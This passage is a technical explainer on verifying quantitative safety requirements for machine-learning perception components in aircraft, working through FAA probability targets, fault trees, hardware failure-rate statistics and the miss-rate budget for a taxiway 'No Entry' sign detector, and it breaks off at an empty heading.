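# Using operational data to verify quantitative safety requirements for machine-learning components in aircraft

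## Safety targets and the classifier that must meet them

Civil aircraft must meet quantitative safety objectives, which set the highest acceptable average probability of a failure condition, per flight hour or per flight. A failure condition is a state that results from one or more system failures and affects the aircraft or the people in it, such as the loss of all cockpit displays or a warning that fails to sound. Before a regulator approves the aircraft, the manufacturer must show that its systems meet these objectives. For hardware, records from aircraft already in service help to show this.

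Aircraft designers now want to use machine learning for tasks such as recognising runway signs or spotting other aircraft in a camera image. Such a system learns from examples, and some of its answers will be wrong. Whether data from real flights can show that its error rate is low enough depends a good deal on what the limit applies to and what counts as one chance to fail.

### From severity to a number

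A safety assessment begins with the aircraft's functions. For each function, engineers ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly, and they grade the severity of the worst credible effect. That grade determines the numerical safety target. The scale below, for large aeroplanes, comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

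| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to work reliably, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ |

These targets are orders of magnitude. The FAA may accept a calculated value up to twice the limit for a major condition, and up to three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic one. For minor conditions, it gives 10⁻³ only as a reference value, and applicants need not prove by calculation that they meet it. A catastrophic condition must meet its limit and must also not result from any single failure, however improbable that failure is.

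The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authorities put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them. The resulting figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition was calculated from these estimates and never measured.

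Each limit applies to the average number of occurrences expected per flight hour, taken over the life of every aeroplane of the type. If a failure condition can arise only in one phase of flight, such as taxiing, the FAA says the applicant should not dilute the risk by averaging it over the hours of cruise. The limit then applies per flight, and the applicant divides the risk per flight by one hour, whatever the flight's real length, to compare it with the hourly scale.

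In a separate document, the FAA sets a different scale for small aircraft, which allows the lightest aeroplanes higher probabilities for the severe conditions. The target can also depend on how an aircraft is used. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency plans to hold electric vertical-take-off aircraft to 10⁻⁹ if they carry passengers over congested areas.

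### Dividing the target among components

A limit on a failure condition says nothing yet about any one component. To get from one to the other, engineers draw a fault tree. The failure condition stands at the top, and below it stand the events that could bring it about. An OR gate means that any one of the events below suffices, and for rare events their probabilities roughly add up. An AND gate means that all of them must happen together, so that their probabilities multiply. Here is a small tree, with invented numbers, for a system that warns pilots as they taxi towards a closed area:

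```
No warning when one is needed: 1 × 10⁻³ per flight
  OR
  ├── camera or computer hardware fails: 3 × 10⁻⁴
  ├── sign goes undetected: 6 × 10⁻⁴
  └── no signal reaches the crew: 1 × 10⁻⁴
        AND
        ├── cockpit display fails: 1 × 10⁻²
        └── warning tone fails: 1 × 10⁻²
```

The designer may shift budget between the branches as long as the total holds. Better hardware would leave more room for undetected signs.

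The AND gate makes the strictest targets achievable. In the FAA's example, one pair of failures has rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ per hour. Over a flight of 2.5 hours, their probabilities are 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the chance of both on the same flight is 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰. Neither part alone comes close to 10⁻⁹. But the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If the display and the tone in the tree above share a power supply, a power failure disables both. If an applicant cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats the set as a single failure.

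### Why software gets a level and no number

Hardware degrades physically and fails at a time nobody can predict. Engineers call this a random hardware failure, and a rate describes it well. Conventional software does not degrade. It has systematic failures, in which a programmer's mistake is present from delivery and the program fails whenever the triggering conditions recur.

The FAA distinguishes errors from failures. An error is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation that may cause a failure. Engineers can find errors in simple systems by exhaustive testing, but complex systems have too many states to test or even list. For these, the FAA accepts development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors, with more rigour where the consequences of failure are worse. The degree of rigour is called the development assurance level. It runs from A,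 for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E, for functions whose failure has no effect on safety.

Severity determines both the safety objective and the assurance level, but developing software to level A does not guarantee a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the guidelines for airborne software deliberately avoid any notion of failure probability, and that standard practice leaves errors in conventional software out of the fault tree.

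The level also does not describe the quality of a given program. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel designed a neural network that reads airport signs and considered three uses for it. They assign level D if it only reads signs aloud to the pilot, C if it can brake the aircraft after an ignored warning, and B or A if the aircraft is fully autonomous. All three uses involve the same network, so its error rate on any given set of images is the same.

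A level is not enough for a trained network, even though the network is software too, because careful development does not remove its errors. Its code can be free of mistakes and it can still give wrong answers for some images. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives several reasons: distant or rain-blurred objects are ambiguous, training data have gaps and wrong labels, and training favours common cases over rare ones. A network may also rely on the wrong feature, like one that told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. The National Academies conclude that machine-learnt perception will never be perfect and that designers have to allow for this.

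Pai therefore expects regulators to require both an assurance level and a quantitative safety objective for machine-learning components. His fault tree includes the network's insufficient performance as a basic event with a probability, alongside hardware failures. He acknowledges that this departs from conventional practice, and much of the disagreement over operational data stems from this step.

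### What it means for a classifier to fail

A classifier is a trained model that assigns each input to a class, here usually "object present" or "object absent". It can miss an object (a false negative) or report one that is not there (a false positive). Designers can usually make one of these errors rarer by changing how much evidence the system needs before it reports a detection, but the other then becomes more common. A missed sign leaves a distracted crew without a warning, while repeated false alarms may lead the crew to ignore the system.

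No classifier works in all conditions, so developers specify an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it has to work. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes such a domain by parameters of the surroundings (rain, brightness, blur), of the operation (altitude, pitch angle) and of the system's own health (such as a failed sensor). For each parameter, developers state the permitted range and, where relevant, how often different values occur. For their sign reader, Dmitriev and colleagues specified normal lighting, clear visibility, a distance of less than 75 metres and an angle of at most 20 degrees to either side.

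It is hard to specify the domain correctly before operation. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a learnt take-off component specified for speeds up to Mach 0.4. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed that speed during take-off. If the designers meant to include them, a requirement is missing, and the gap would become apparent only in operation.

A demand is one occasion on which the component must respond correctly. For a sign detector, this is a better unit than the flight hour, because an aircraft encounters no signs during a ten-hour cruise. The failure probability per demand is the long-run share of demands on which the component fails under a stated mix of conditions, and that mix is part of the definition. As Pai stresses, a network that no longer learns always gives the same answer to the same image, so any randomness comes from which images it receives. If the aircraft moves to a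 foggier set of airports, the failure probability may change even though the network has not.

### The sign detector

One example is a system built around a neural network, assessed in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). Pai later revised both the architecture and the assessment. A forward-facing camera films while the aircraft taxis, and the network checks each image for a "No Entry" sign, which marks an area that aircraft must not enter. The system applies a simple rule to 12 of the network's responses and confirms the sign if enough of them are detections. It then alerts the crew. It could also apply the brakes, but Pai does not consider that function.

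The aircraft may taxi at 30 knots, about 15.4 metres per second, and detection need not begin until the sign is 85 metres away. A pilot who takes 3 seconds to react covers 46 metres in that time, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20 metres. On these figures alone, about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, remain for detection, so all 12 images show the same sign on the same approach.

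The original assessment classed only the unneeded alert as a malfunction and treated the missing alert as a loss of the function. Pai corrects this by counting both as malfunctions, because the network can miss a sign even when all the equipment is working. He then analyzes only missing alerts, assuming that nothing in the scene could be mistaken for a "No Entry" sign, and admits that ignoring false positives makes the requirements too optimistic.

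A malfunction of the alert counts as minor because the system only backs up the pilots, who must still look out for the signs themselves. The limit for a minor malfunction is 10⁻³ per flight hour, which Pai takes from the FAA's document for small aeroplanes. In the fault tree, the limit for missed detections is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Halving this to allow for an average of two signs per flight and an average flight of four hours gives an effective limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴.

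It is unclear what the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ applies to. Pai writes "per flight" in some places and "per taxi operation" in others, although a flight normally includes one taxi before take-off and another after landing. Halving the flight's limit of 4 × 10⁻⁴ to allow for two signs makes sense only if the result applies to a single sign, because two signs at 2 × 10⁻⁴ each add up to 4 × 10⁻⁴. If 2 × 10⁻⁴ were the limit for the whole flight, each sign would be allowed only 10⁻⁴, and the detector's miss rate would have to be half as high. It is therefore sensible to treat one encounter with one sign as one demand and 2 × 10⁻⁴ as the limit per demand. That allows one missed sign in 5,000 encounters or, at two signs per flight, one in 2,500 flights.

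This halving doesn't use the four-hour flight length, but an earlier step may have, since an hourly budget of 10⁻⁴ over four hours gives 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. If so, the assessment spreads a taxiing risk over the cruise, which the FAA advises against for large aeroplanes. Without this spreading, the limit would be 5 × 10⁻⁵ per sign, which is four times stricter.

The choice of severity matters far more. If the system braked by itself and its failure counted as major, the same division of the budget would allow a miss rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per sign, or one miss in 500,000 encounters.

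### Where operational data come from

Operational data are the sensor inputs, outputs and events that an aircraft records in real flights. For a detector like this one, they can come from flight tests, silent running, or use after approval.

In a flight test, the engineers choose the conditions. They can taxi past the same sign at dawn, at noon and in rain, and because they know where the sign stands, they have the ground truth, the reference answer for judging the detector. But flight tests yield few demands. A campaign of 200 flights with two signs each yields 400, and a detector exactly at the limit would miss 0.08 signs on average. Even 400 demands is a lot by research standards. For real-world images of airport signs, Dmitriev and colleagues had about 50 frames, which they took from taxiing videos on YouTube and labelled by hand.

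Silent running means operating the classifier on ordinary flights and recording its output without letting the crew or other systems use it. A missed sign therefore adds no risk to the flight, so an operator can start before approval. The data come from the airports, weather and times of day that the participating aircraft actually encounter. If 100 aircraft each make three flights a day and encounter two signs per flight, there are 600 demands a day, and a detector exactly at the limit would miss a sign about every eight days. Silent running provides no evidence of how pilots respond to the alerts.

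Data from approved use include those responses, and over the years they can exceed every other source in volume. But they arrive after the approval decision, and the system's alerts now affect the data, since a pilot who brakes at an alert changes the images that follow. If the aircraft stores the camera images, engineers can label them afterwards and run a later version of the network on the same scenes. With only a log of alerts, they can't tell a sign the detector missed from a stretch of taxiway with no sign.

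## Estimating hardware failure rates from field data

The camera that feeds the sign detector can fail, so the fault tree must include its failure rate. If the same camera is already used on other aircraft, its manufacturer can estimate the rate by dividing the number of failures by the operating hours. Deciding what counts as a failure and making sure that the hours are comparable take much longer than the calculation.

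### Counting failures and hours

The engineer begins by defining failure. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, leaves the definition to the engineer and the customer. If the failure rate will be used in a fault tree, the definition has to match the event in the tree, which here is a camera that gives the network no usable picture. A camera that freezes and keeps sending the same image has therefore failed. A camera that a mechanic removed on suspicion but the workshop found healthy has probably not failed, unless the fault was intermittent.

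Suppose that 200 aircraft carry two cameras each and that every camera runs for 3,000 hours in a year, for a total of 1.2 million unit-hours. Three cameras fail that year, and mechanics replace each with a new one. The estimated failure rate is 3 / 1,200,000, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is one failure per 400,000 hours.

Nearly all of those hours come from cameras that had not failed when observation ended. Statisticians call such records censored, but their hours still count toward the total. Averaging only the lifetimes of the three failed cameras would give a figure below 3,000 hours.

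NIST measures time in power-on hours. A camera that also runs at the gate accumulates more power-on hours than flight hours, so the engineer must not multiply a rate per power-on hour by flight hours.

### The constant-rate model and the upper bound

Three is a small count, and the same cameras could by chance have had one failure or six. The safety assessment therefore also needs an upper confidence bound. A 95% upper bound is calculated by a method that, if the data collection were repeated many times, would give a limit at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time.

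Computing a bound requires a model of how failures arrive. The usual choice is the constant-rate model, in which a working unit has the same chance of failing in the next hour whatever its age. If the rate is λ per hour and the units run for T hours altogether, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution with mean λT:

```
P(k failures) = (λT)^k × e^(−λT) / k!
```

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which r or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%, where r is the number that actually occurred. At any higher rate, so few failures would be rarer still. The solution uses the chi-square distribution, which is available in printed tables and statistics software:

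```
upper bound = χ²(0.95; 2r + 2) / (2T)
```

Here χ²(0.95; 2r + 2) is the 95th percentile of the chi-square distribution with 2r + 2 degrees of freedom. For three failures, there are eight degrees of freedom and the percentile is 15.51. Dividing this by 2.4 million hours gives 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 2.6 times the estimate.

If nothing has failed, the engineer can calculate the upper bound without a chi-square table. The probability of a failure-free record is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, or 2.996, so the upper bound on λ is about 3/T. The general formula gives the same bound because, as PTC's *Zero Failure Calculations*, a help page for reliability software, explains, a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom is an exponential distribution with mean 2.

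For the 1.2 million camera hours, different failure counts would give these results:

| Failures | Estimate per hour | 95% upper bound per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 14 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 83 × 10⁻⁶ | 98 × 10⁻⁶ |

The precision of a failure-rate estimate depends much more on the number of failures than on the number of units, so very reliable components are the hardest to measure. The upper bound is almost five times the estimate after one failure, but less than a fifth above it after a hundred. NIST notes that a test in which five of ten units fail gives more information than one in which two of a thousand fail.

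When no failures occur in operating time T, an estimated failure rate of zero is too low. Engineers often use the 50% upper confidence bound instead, about 0.7/T, but PTC advises care with this figure. If the true rate were 0.7/T, the chance of seeing no failures in that time would be only about 50%.

Some formulas use 2r degrees of freedom, which is right for a test that stops at the last failure, but a fleet record usually stops on a date. *Confidence Bounds on the Mean Time Between Failure (MTBF)*, from the reliability consultancy Quanterion, explains that in this case 2r ignores the hours after the last failure and gives no bound when nothing fails. For the cameras, 2r would give 5.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is too low.

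The bound of 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour can now go into the fault tree. Over a four-hour flight, it gives a failure probability of at most 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, less than a tenth of the 3 × 10⁻⁴ that the invented tree allowed for camera and computer hardware.

### Why the method suits hardware

The calculation treats 400 cameras running for 3,000 hours each as if they were one camera running for 137 years. This strong assumption is reasonable because of how hardware fails and how airlines maintain it.

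Hardware fails from physical causes such as a cracked solder joint or moisture in a connector. Some physical causes occur at a steady average rate, such as the arrival of cosmic-ray particles in NIST's example. If one hit can break a part, the part also fails at a constant rate. The cameras share a design and a production line, so the operating hours of one are evidence about the others. A cracked solder joint in one camera does not crack the joints in the rest, so three failures are three separate pieces of evidence.

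Maintenance records provide the number of failures, because a failed camera stays failed until a mechanic replaces it. The workshop can then open the camera and find the broken part. As long as the manufacturer doesn't change the design, failure data from last year's operating hours also apply to the cameras it delivers this year.

### Where hardware strains the method

Failure rates typically follow a bathtub curve. They start high, fall over several weeks or a few months as units with manufacturing defects fail, stay level for most of the useful life, and then rise as parts wear out. The constant-rate model fits only the level period, so the FAA asks applicants to use mature constant rates, taken from after the early failures and before wear-out.

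For parts that wear out, engineers often use the Weibull model, in which the share of units that have failed by age t is

```
F(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/α)^γ)
```

The parameter α sets the time scale and γ sets the shape. If γ is 1, the failure rate is constant. If γ is greater than 1, the rate rises with age, and if it is less than 1, the rate falls. NIST gives the example of a car fuel pump with γ = 1.5 and α = 8,000 hours that runs for 800 hours a year. About 30% of these pumps fail within five years. Only about 3% fail in the first year, so an engineer who had one year of data and assumed a constant rate would predict about 15% over five years, half the true figure. The camera record has the same weakness, because no camera in it ran for more than 3,000 hours and it therefore contains no evidence about a camera with 20,000 hours of use. For components like this, the FAA accepts an analysis that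 sets a replacement time, so that mechanics replace the part before its failure rate climbs.

Hours logged before a design change may not reflect the current system's reliability. NIST gives data from a test in which a system failed ten times in 1,500 hours while engineers were improving it. Three of the failures came in the first 43 hours, and only two came after hour 800. Dividing hours by failures gives an average of 150 hours between failures, but a model that allows for the improvement gives about 310 hours at the end of the test. The average understates the improved system's reliability because it includes the early hours. If a change made a system less reliable, pooling old and new hours would hide the problem.

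A common cause can also make several units fail together. The FAA's list of possible common causes includes loss of electrical power, contamination by fluids, local fires and maintenance errors. If one faulty batch of connectors disabled all three cameras, the record contains one independent event rather than the three that the formula assumes, and the next bad batch could disable thirty. The bound is then unreliable, because the Poisson model assumes that failures occur independently.

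Faults can also go unreported. The FAA notes that some hidden failures are found only when the workshop tests a unit after its removal. If mechanics had overlooked three more failed cameras, the true count would be six and the upper bound would be 9.9 × 10⁻⁶. An unnoticed failure also raises the failure probability in the fault tree, because the camera remains failed on the following flights. If 100 hours can pass before anyone notices, the probability that the camera has already failed can reach 6.5 × 10⁻⁴, more than twice the whole hardware budget.

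Failure rates also depend on the environment. Many electronic failures involve chemical reactions that speed up with heat, an effect engineers describe with the Arrhenius equation. The equation's key parameter, the activation energy, determines how strongly temperature affects the failure rate. With an activation energy of 0.5 electronvolts, a camera in a housing at 55 °C would fail about 2.3 times as often as one at 40 °C. The FAA therefore wants applicants who rely on experience with similar equipment to allow for differences in design, duty cycle and environment.

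### Handbooks, laboratory tests and service records

A new component has no service record, so engineers may start by predicting its failure rate from a reliability handbook. Handbooks such as the US military's MIL-HDBK-217F give typical failure rates for resistors, connectors, chips and other parts, with factors that adjust the rates for temperature, environment and quality. If the component fails as soon as any part fails, and the parts fail independently, its failure rate is the sum of theirs. The prediction is based on average parts from the past, which may differ considerably from those in the new component.

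Laboratory tests use the actual component, but a good component rarely fails under normal conditions, so engineers run it much hotter and convert the measured failure rate to the rate at normal temperature. According to NIST, raising the temperature from 25 °C to 125 °C makes failures come 133 times faster if the activation energy is 0.5 electronvolts, and 17,597 times faster if it is 1.0. An engineer who assumes the wrong activation energy can therefore misjudge the normal failure rate by a factor of a hundred. Each failure mechanism has its own conversion factor, so engineers must analyse the mechanisms separately and then add up the rates.

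Service records need no such conversion. The FAA asks for them where they exist, provided they come from the same or similar components in the same or a similar environment. If a system is similar to one already in use, a satisfactory service history and a review of the design and installation are usually enough for a major failure condition. The applicant must list the differences between the two systems and explain why the history still applies.

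Engineers can also combine these sources into a single estimate. In the Bayesian method NIST describes, the engineer expresses earlier evidence as a number of failures in a number of hours, then adds the new failures and hours. In NIST's example, tests at the supplier's site count as 2 failures in 1,400 hours. A new test adds 2 failures in 1,909 hours, for a total of 4 in 3,309. The combined evidence gives an 80% probability that the mean time between failures is above 600 hours.

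The new test alone would support only about 446 hours at 80% confidence. The rest of the 600 hours comes from the supplier's data, so the figure depends on the judgement that those data are relevant. If the supplier tested under gentler conditions, 600 hours is too high.

### Rates too low to observe

No fleet record can directly confirm the rates that the strictest targets require. Engineers calculate them from components instead. One example in the FAA's guidance involves three failures that together cause a catastrophic condition:

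| Failure | Rate per hour | Hours it may go unnoticed or occur in | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active failure in flight | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| First hidden failure | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 4 × 10⁻³ |
| Second hidden failure | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The product is 10⁻¹⁰ per flight. Ordinary service records could support each component rate, since 750,000 failure-free hours would support even the lowest at 95% confidence. Airlines would need 30 billion flights without the event to support the product by direct observation.

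The calculation magnifies any error in its inputs. If all three true rates were twice their estimates, the true result would be eight times the calculated one. The FAA acknowledges that component failure data are typically imprecise and asks applicants to allow for this conservatively.

Dependence between the failures is a greater danger. A single cause that produced all three on one flight in 100 million would be a hundred times as likely as the calculated combination. Component records are unlikely to reveal such a cause, so engineers have to search the design for it. They look at equipment installed close together, at outside events such as fire, bird strike or a burst tyre, and at design or maintenance errors that affect several components. The FAA also does not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if service experience shows that a catastrophic condition can occur.

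### The same assumptions for a classifier

All of this applies to the computer that runs a classifier, but the trained model fails differently. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) stress in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that data determine the model's behaviour, whereas instructions determine the behaviour of conventional software. They write that errors can come from gaps in the training data, a type of model that is too limited, or a training process that stops short of the best solution. Whether such errors have a probability in the same sense as hardware failures is disputed.

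| Hardware | Classifier |
|---|---|
| Physical damage causes failures. | Particular inputs cause failures in an undamaged model. |
| Each unit has its own defects and mostly fails separately. | Copies of one model share every error. |
| The failure rate is level until parts wear out. | The model does not wear out, but its failure rate can change when its inputs change. |
| Operating hours measure the opportunity to fail. | Demands, such as encounters with signs, measure the opportunity to fail. |
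| A failed unit usually stays failed until a mechanic replaces it. | The model can miss one sign and detect the next. |
| The workshop can find the broken part. | The workshop finds nothing broken, and only the ground truth reveals the miss. |
| A new unit removes the fault. | A new copy contains the same error. |
| A design change affects identifiable parts. | Retraining can change the answer to any input. |
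| Past and future units work in similar physical environments. | Past and future inputs come from a similar mix of airports, weather and light. |
| A second unit protects against separate failures of the first. | A second copy with the same image gives the same wrong answer. |

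## The case for measuring a classifier like a component

A camera and a trained network fail for different reasons, but over many flights each fails at some average rate. On this view, engineers can give the network a failure probability, enter it in the fault tree beside the camera's, and check it by counting failures.

### The randomness is in the images

Imagine a list of every image that the camera could deliver in service, with the share of occasions on which each one occurs. Pai defines the network's failure probability as the combined share of the images it gets wrong:

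```
P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) × P(x)
```

Here P(x) is the probability that image x occurs, and 1_f(x) is 1 if the network f classifies x incorrectly and 0 if it classifies x correctly. Once training ends, every value of 1_f(x) is fixed. Only P(x) involves chance, because nobody knows which images will occur on the next flight.

Opinion polls rest on the same idea. Just before an election, most voters have made up their minds, so their answers aren't random. A definite share of voters still supports each party, and a pollster can estimate that share by questioning voters picked at random.

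In established aviation practice, only hardware is treated as failing at random. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes this practice in its 2024 concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. A network's mistakes are considered systematic, like a programmer's, so a critic can object that each one is either present or absent and has no rate.

The reply is that the failures have a rate even though the mistake that causes them does not. A misprint in a maintenance manual is always wrong, but how often it misleads mechanics depends on how often they open that page. Similarly, how often the network misses signs depends on how often flights produce the images it gets wrong.

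This reply applies equally to conventional software. A program with a bug also fails with some frequency for a given mix of inputs, and software reliability engineers have long worked with such frequencies. Aviation can leave software failure frequencies out of the fault tree because development assurance aims to find and correct every bug. A trained network keeps some of its errors, and leaving those out would give them a probability of zero, which is certainly too low.

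### Failure probability and generalisation error

Pai also shows that this failure probability is a quantity that machine-learning researchers already know how to estimate. Generalisation error is a model's expected loss on new inputs from a specified distribution, where the loss is a penalty for each answer. Under zero-one loss, a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0. With y for the correct answer, the proof takes a few lines:

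```
generalisation error = Σ(x,y) 1_f(x) × P(x, y)
                     = Σ(x) 1_f(x) × Σ(y) P(x, y)
                     = Σ(x) 1_f(x) × P(x)
                     = P(failure)
```

The first line averages the penalty over all pairs of image and correct answer. The second moves the penalty outside the inner sum, since the penalty depends only on the image. Summing P(x, y) over all correct answers gives the probability of the image, and the result is the definition of failure probability.

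The proof is short because the two ideas are nearly the same. If a quantity is 1 at every failure and 0 otherwise, its average is the share of failures. A safety engineer can therefore use the statistical methods developed for generalisation error, including formulas for the size of a test set.

The result holds only for zero-one loss. Engineers usually train networks on a different loss, which also depends on how confident each answer is, so a low training loss is not the same as a low failure probability. The second line of the proof also assumes that each image has a single correct answer. A distant sign in rain may produce the same pixels as another object, and then no answer to that image is right every time. The equality still holds if engineers judge each answer against the real scene, but training cannot bring the error on such images to zero.

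For the sign detector, Pai considers only images that contain a sign. The generalisation error is then the probability that the network misses the sign in one image, and the false negative rate on a test set estimates it.

### One model in one mix of conditions

Because P(x) comes from the flights, the same network can have different failure probabilities at different airlines. Here is an example with invented numbers:

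| Conditions | Missed signs per encounter | Share at airline A | Share at airline B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 80% | 60% |
| Rain | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 15% | 30% |
| Low sun | 2 × 10⁻³ | 5% | 10% |
| **All conditions** | | **2.0 × 10⁻⁴** | **3.5 × 10⁻⁴** |

The network just meets the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at airline A and misses it by a wide margin at airline B. A failure probability therefore applies to one version of the model and one operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input or condition occurs. Retraining the network or moving it to different routes requires a new estimate. Pai adds that the probability stays constant only while the mix of inputs is stable, so the assessment has to include how long that stability is expected to last. He also wants the profile to include abnormal inputs, so that a network that fails on slightly disturbed images gets a higher failure probability.

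Hardware failure rates also depend on conditions, but engineers can use the Arrhenius equation to convert a failure rate from one temperature to another. They have no comparable way to convert a classifier's miss rate from one set of airports to another.

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023), from the aircraft company Xwing and Stanford University, was an early attempt to calculate such a number. It examines a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The paper treats the network as a black box and compares this to how engineers qualify hardware. The developer lists the conditions of use and their expected proportions, and the network's failure probability over that mix must stay within a set limit. For the runway detector, the paper uses a notional limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach.

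Failures at that level are too rare to find by simulating conditions at random. Durand and colleagues therefore used an algorithm that selects which conditions to simulate, records where the detector fails and fits a simple statistical model of the boundary between success and failure. It then weights the predicted failures by how often the conditions occur. In a demonstration with two conditions, distance and glide-slope angle, they stopped the algorithm early, after 33 rounds. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, or 58 times the limit. One remedy they suggest is to keep the same network but use the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where they say it could meet the limit.

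The estimate doesn't quite match the limit, because the algorithm draws one distance at random and so estimates the chance of failure at one moment of an approach. The limit covers the whole approach, during which the aircraft passes through every distance. The estimate also depends on the simulator. Confirming a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ directly at 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure, and the real images that Durand and colleagues set aside for testing came from only nine flights.

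### What EASA asks for

EASA's concept paper uses measured error as an input to the safety assessment. When the assessment has to be quantitative, the applicant's performance figures should give a conservative estimate of the probability of each type of failure. One way EASA suggests to do this is to use the out-of-sample error, its term for generalisation error. The applicant measures the in-sample error, which is the error on the data used to develop the model, and adds an allowance for the generalisation gap, the amount by which the error on new inputs may be higher. If a network missed the sign in 6% of its training images and the gap were at most 3 percentage points, the out-of-sample error would be at most 9%.

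The measure of error has to fit the hazard. If a detector receives 1,000 images, ten of which contain a sign, and never reports a sign, it is right 99% of the time but misses every sign.

EASA warns that these errors are averages. An airline whose aircraft pass 5,000 signs equally often could have a detector that always misses one of them and never misses the others. The detector's average miss rate would be 2 × 10⁻⁴, exactly at the limit, but crews approaching that sign would have no protection.

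Supporters of the component view can answer that the detector meets its target because the safety objective is an average over the whole fleet. But this detector's failures all happen in the same place, where an engineer could find and deal with them, whereas a random camera failure could happen on any approach. EASA therefore asks applicants to look for parts of the operational design domain where errors are concentrated, and to respond by changing the design, restricting use or adding other protection.

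EASA is cautious about the whole method. In an earlier draft, it told applicants to feed the model's error rates into the fault tree. It dropped that instruction from the matching passage of the final version, and says in a footnote there that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging. For the time being, EASA will not accept machine-learning components that need development assurance level A or B. That excludes the functions with the strictest numerical targets and leaves those like the sign alert, whose failure is minor. In 2026, EASA released a further version for comment that adds reinforcement learning and more highly automated systems.

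Engineers have begun to apply the guidance to other kinds of model. In *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a master's thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, Dalla Corte (2026) considers models that output a number, such as a predicted change of course. He measures safety by the rate at which the model's outputs exceed a set threshold, so each output counts as a pass or a failure. He leaves converting this rate to a failure probability per flight hour for future work.

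### From twelve images to one sign

EASA also expects applicants to work out how later processing changes the model's failure probability. For the sign detector, this step makes the target look achievable. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of 12 images, so the network does not have to recognise 99.98% of images.

Pai models the 12 answers as independent trials, each with the same miss probability p. The probability of missing the sign then follows from the binomial distribution:

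```
P(sign missed) = Σ(k = 7 to 12) C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k)
```

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 12 images the network misses. If p is 0.1, the term for exactly 7 misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The remaining terms bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴. The total reaches that limit when p is about 0.124. Pai therefore requires the network to miss at most 10% of images, which leaves some margin.

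Changing the number of detections required has a large effect, as the same formula shows:

| Detections required out of 12 | Probability of missing the sign if p = 0.1 | Highest p that meets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.083 |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.124 |
| 5 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.173 |

Requiring fewer detections also makes false alerts more likely, and because Pai's calculation leaves those out, it cannot show which threshold is best overall.

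In their original assessment, Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues required 5 detections and allowed a per-image miss probability of up to 0.19. They used the Poisson distribution, which Pai considers poorly justified here. By the binomial formula, a network with p = 0.19 would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

Pai sets the tolerable share of missed images per group of 12 at 0.187, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation, so three misses are enough to exceed it. A network that misses exactly 10% of images, as Pai permits, would have three or more misses in about 11% of groups. The figure can therefore serve as a guide to typical performance, but if it applied to every approach, an acceptable network would often exceed it.

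Pai acknowledges that successive images of one sign are not independent. He defends the formula for setting requirements but says that engineers must not use it to verify them. If the network missed either all 12 images of a sign or none, a miss rate of 10% per image would also be a miss rate of 10% per sign, which is 500 times the limit. Engineers should therefore measure the miss rate per sign directly rather than calculate it from the miss rate per image.

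### How many observations are enough

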